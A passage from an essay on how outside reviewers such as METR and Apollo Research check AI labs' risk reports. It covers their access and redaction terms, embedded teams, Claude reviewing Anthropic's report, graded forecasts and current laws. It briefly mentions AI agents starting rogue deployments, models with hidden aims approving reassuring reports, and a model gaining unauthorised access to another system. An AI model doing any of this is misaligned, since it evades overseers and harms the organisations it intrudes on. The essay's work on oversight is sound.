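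The comparison also fails in other ways. The Gujarat auditors were reporting false numbers, whereas METR has repeatedly published conclusions that Anthropic would have preferred to avoid, such as its finding that the July models had plausibly crossed a threshold. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again, and a second team could repeat a test of a model's hacking skills, but nobody can check a judgment of "low risk" by repeating a measurement. The auditors also reported to a regulator that could punish a factory, while METR mostly reports to the public.

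Random assignment would be difficult because few leading labs exist and few teams can review them. Repeated measurement would be easier to adopt. A second team, chosen by someone other than the lab, could redo a random tenth of the first team's analysis with the same access, and neither team would know in advance which tenth it would be.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR's terms have improved since 2025, when some of its agreements still let companies approve its evaluation reports before publication.

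| Review | What reviewers could see | Limits on what they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | The unredacted report, an internal draft review, sample data and answers from staff | Small redactions to Anthropic's report; answers to METR's checklist stayed private |
| METR on four companies, February to March 2026 | Their strongest internal models, including raw reasoning, and other non-public information | No company approval of the report, but companies could redact non-public information or leave silently |
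| METR on research acceleration at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Data on training, computing power and internal models' scores, and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| METR team embedded at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Internal tools, with access similar to an employee's | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions; facts learned only from staff need its confirmation |

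METR's 2025 review led Anthropic to revise the report under review before readers saw it. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three significant and nine minor. Anthropic had addressed many of the problems in between, although some of the remaining issues were new. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also gave more detail on how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between models. METR also checked the redactions and concluded that they were justified.

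Access to unpublished material can also help reviewers find weaknesses that they would miss in a finished report. For its review of the February 2026 report, METR received the list of survey questions, details of how Anthropic had followed up with respondents, and some results from internal monitoring for signs of faster research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. If METR had seen only a summary of the answers, it would have found it much harder to tell how little the survey could show.

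In the pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, any company could withdraw without METR telling anyone. These four stayed, but readers cannot know whether another company joined and left. METR also disclosed subtler pressures. It challenged only the more serious redactions, to preserve its working relationships. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but these choices all favoured the companies, and readers could not have detected them if METR had not said so.

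The assessment of research acceleration is the clearest case of a reviewer being able to publish its main conclusions freely but not most of the key evidence for them. Anthropic redacted what METR, the reviewer, called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying that the information could speed up other developers. METR could still disclose that its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

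The public evidence is weaker than METR's verdict suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimated speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from all developers. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. The unpublished evidence might help to choose between these explanations, but METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the points where experts could most easily disagree. They also cannot check its view of what might slow further acceleration because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted that analysis.

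A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full version. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make its work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and argued that commercial sensitivity justifies withholding the material from the public but not from a committee.

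Byrne is right that Anthropic's stated reason does not apply to confidential disclosure, apart from the risk of a leak. But members of parliament probably could not judge training data themselves, so they would need their own technical team to tell them whether METR had interpreted the evidence correctly.

### Embedded reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, and compared the idea to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. Six METR employees have since started working in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment and with its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that the company cannot veto their reports.

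Reviewers inside the company can notice things they did not know to ask about. In 2025, METR had to send Anthropic questions about the assumptions METR considered most important, and then rely on the answers. A reviewer with an employee's access can look at the monitoring records directly, which should help with finding overlooked failures like the unfiltered contractor platforms.

The banking comparison exaggerates METR's power. Bank supervisors can order a bank to change, and the bank cannot dismiss them. METR can only publish its findings, and Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Anthropic also chooses whether to give other outsiders access. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing.

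METR is also small: Gyges puts its staff at about 35, compared with thousands at Anthropic. The assessment of research acceleration took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, which is enough to study one question closely but not to check a whole company. Anthropic has other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent and should not hold equity in the company. METR's team holds no equity, but working from Anthropic's offices and with its equipment makes full independence harder.

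OpenAI's agreements, signed on 16 November, are narrower. Mowshowitz welcomes them but says they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but the first phase covers no other runs. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes its work closer to consultancy than to an audit.

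Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, has the assignment that is easiest to check. A team of six will spend four months assessing four claims. A single clear case would refute one of them, the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

Apollo's terms restrict how it can publish what OpenAI employees say. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. These rules guard against publishing rumours as fact, but they may also make staff more cautious, since a request for confirmation could reveal who talked.

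### Claude as a reviewer

Claude's review of Anthropic's August report revealed a dispute inside the company over the misalignment rating. This helps readers because a rating that divided the staff deserves less confidence than one everybody accepted. An AI reviewer can also read far more than a human team, costs little, and can review every draft.

Claude has a conflict of interest in reviewing Anthropic's work, because Anthropic trained it, wrote its instructions, chose what it saw and decided to publish the result. Employees who review their company's work have a similar conflict, but they can resign or take their concerns to a regulator. Claude is also the product under review. If Claude models had hidden aims, a Claude reviewer might share them and have a reason to approve a reassuring report. Its approval is therefore least useful as evidence about misalignment, where readers most need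 an independent opinion. METR had a milder form of this problem when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack in which that model had taken part.

Anthropic could measure how well Claude reviews drafts by inserting one known error into each of 20 drafts and counting how many Claude finds. One error might be a missing survey reply recorded as a "no", the mistake METR found in the February report. The errors would have to be new, because a recent model may have read METR's review during training. If Claude found only five, a review in which it reported no errors would be weak evidence that a draft had none. But even a perfect score would show only that Claude can spot flaws in a text. Claude could not have learned from the February report that the filters were off on the contractor platforms, because the report's writers did not know.

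A model from another developer would reduce the conflict of interest. Anthropic would probably not want to send confidential material to a rival, but it could run a downloadable model on its own computers. Anthropic would still control what that model read, so it would need to publish the instructions and the complete review, or let METR run the exercise.

### Who checks the reviewers

Outside reviewers can make the same errors as the people they review. When METR judged Anthropic's July models in November, it already knew how much progress had since sped up, and nobody can fully set aside what they know. A second team could help by working only from documents that existed in July. If that team had not heard about the later acceleration and also found a crossing plausible, hindsight would be a much less likely explanation for METR's finding. Heuer's question for overseers, whether the opposite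 outcome would have looked just as predictable, is an easier check.

Outside reviewers also make forecasts. In its report on the four companies, METR judged that AI agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to stop. It expected the plausible robustness of these deployments to "increase substantially in the coming months". That forecast has no probability, no date and no definition of "substantially", so METR will have as much freedom in grading it as Anthropic has with "very low". METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026, which would be a good time to put numbers on both the old forecast and the next one.

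Publishing evidence lets other people judge the reviewer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders cannot tell a thorough evaluator from a friendly one by a high-level verdict alone. She thinks readers should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to rely on them for every difficult judgment. Her example is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. METR withheld its prompts and code but published enough detail for a careful reader to form an independent opinion. By that standard, the acceleration assessment published six weeks after her essay was a step back because of Anthropic's redactions.

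Cotra also doubts that verification is the most urgent task. Labs' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, so she wants investigators to produce new evidence instead of checking whatever claims labs make. Her argument is persuasive for questions that nobody can test well yet, but labs could make many of their claims precise enough to check now.

### A record that outsiders could check

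A reviewer does not need exceptional access to grade a forecast if the lab has prepared for it. The record needs four parts: predictions with dates and probabilities, rules for deciding whether they came true, a named outsider who applies the rules, and publication of every miss. A lab could write, for example:

- **Prediction:** There is a 10% chance that, by 30 June 2027, anyone will find that one of the models in this report gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system before the report's date.
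- **Rule:** An attempt that failed does not count. Access does, even if the model believed it was in a simulation.
- **Grader:** METR will decide, using the lab's logs and any outside complaints.
- **Publication:** The lab will publish every case and METR's verdict, including cases about which they disagree.

The wording would have covered the January 2026 incident that Anthropic did not discover until August. But a lab could make the prediction look good by not searching its logs, so the rule should also specify the search, and the grader should test that search by planting fake incidents. One such prediction would prove little, but 50 across several reports would be enough for a rough check of calibration.

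Publishing some predictions could help an attacker or a competitor. The lab could give those predictions to the grader in a sealed file, publish how many there were, and release the scores later. Redaction does much less damage when someone outside the lab holds the complete list from the start, because the lab can't drop the predictions that failed.

Current rules require only parts of this record. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but they do not have to use any. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith, so a developer does not violate it by publishing an honest rating that turns out to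 be wrong.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the EU published in July 2025. The code comes closest to asking for dated predictions where it has companies estimate when they expect to have a model that reaches a higher risk level than any of their existing ones. They may express this estimate as a probability distribution. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

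According to Anthropic, companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later. The commitments are voluntary.

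| Part of the record | SB 53 | EU code of practice | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated predictions | No | Partly, for new levels of risk | No |
| Rules for deciding whether they came true | No | No | No |
| Named outside grader | No, only disclosure of any evaluators used | Outside evaluators for many models, but not for past predictions | Outside auditors, but no duty to grade past predictions |
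| Every miss published | No, though the state receives reports of critical incidents | No, though regulators receive reports of serious incidents | No |

Incident reports cover only part of what a reviewer needs. SB 53 defines a critical incident mostly as one involving death, injury or a clear rise in catastrophic risk, so the false police tip would probably not have qualified. The eleven-month gap in the weapons filters might not have qualified either, although it led the company to correct its February rating.

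An auditor could meet the December deadline while examining only whether a company follows its current procedures, as Anthropic's existing annual check does. The standards due in January could instead require auditors to revisit each rating that is at least a year old and state whether the lab would still give it, what evidence the lab has for that answer, and whether the auditors agree.
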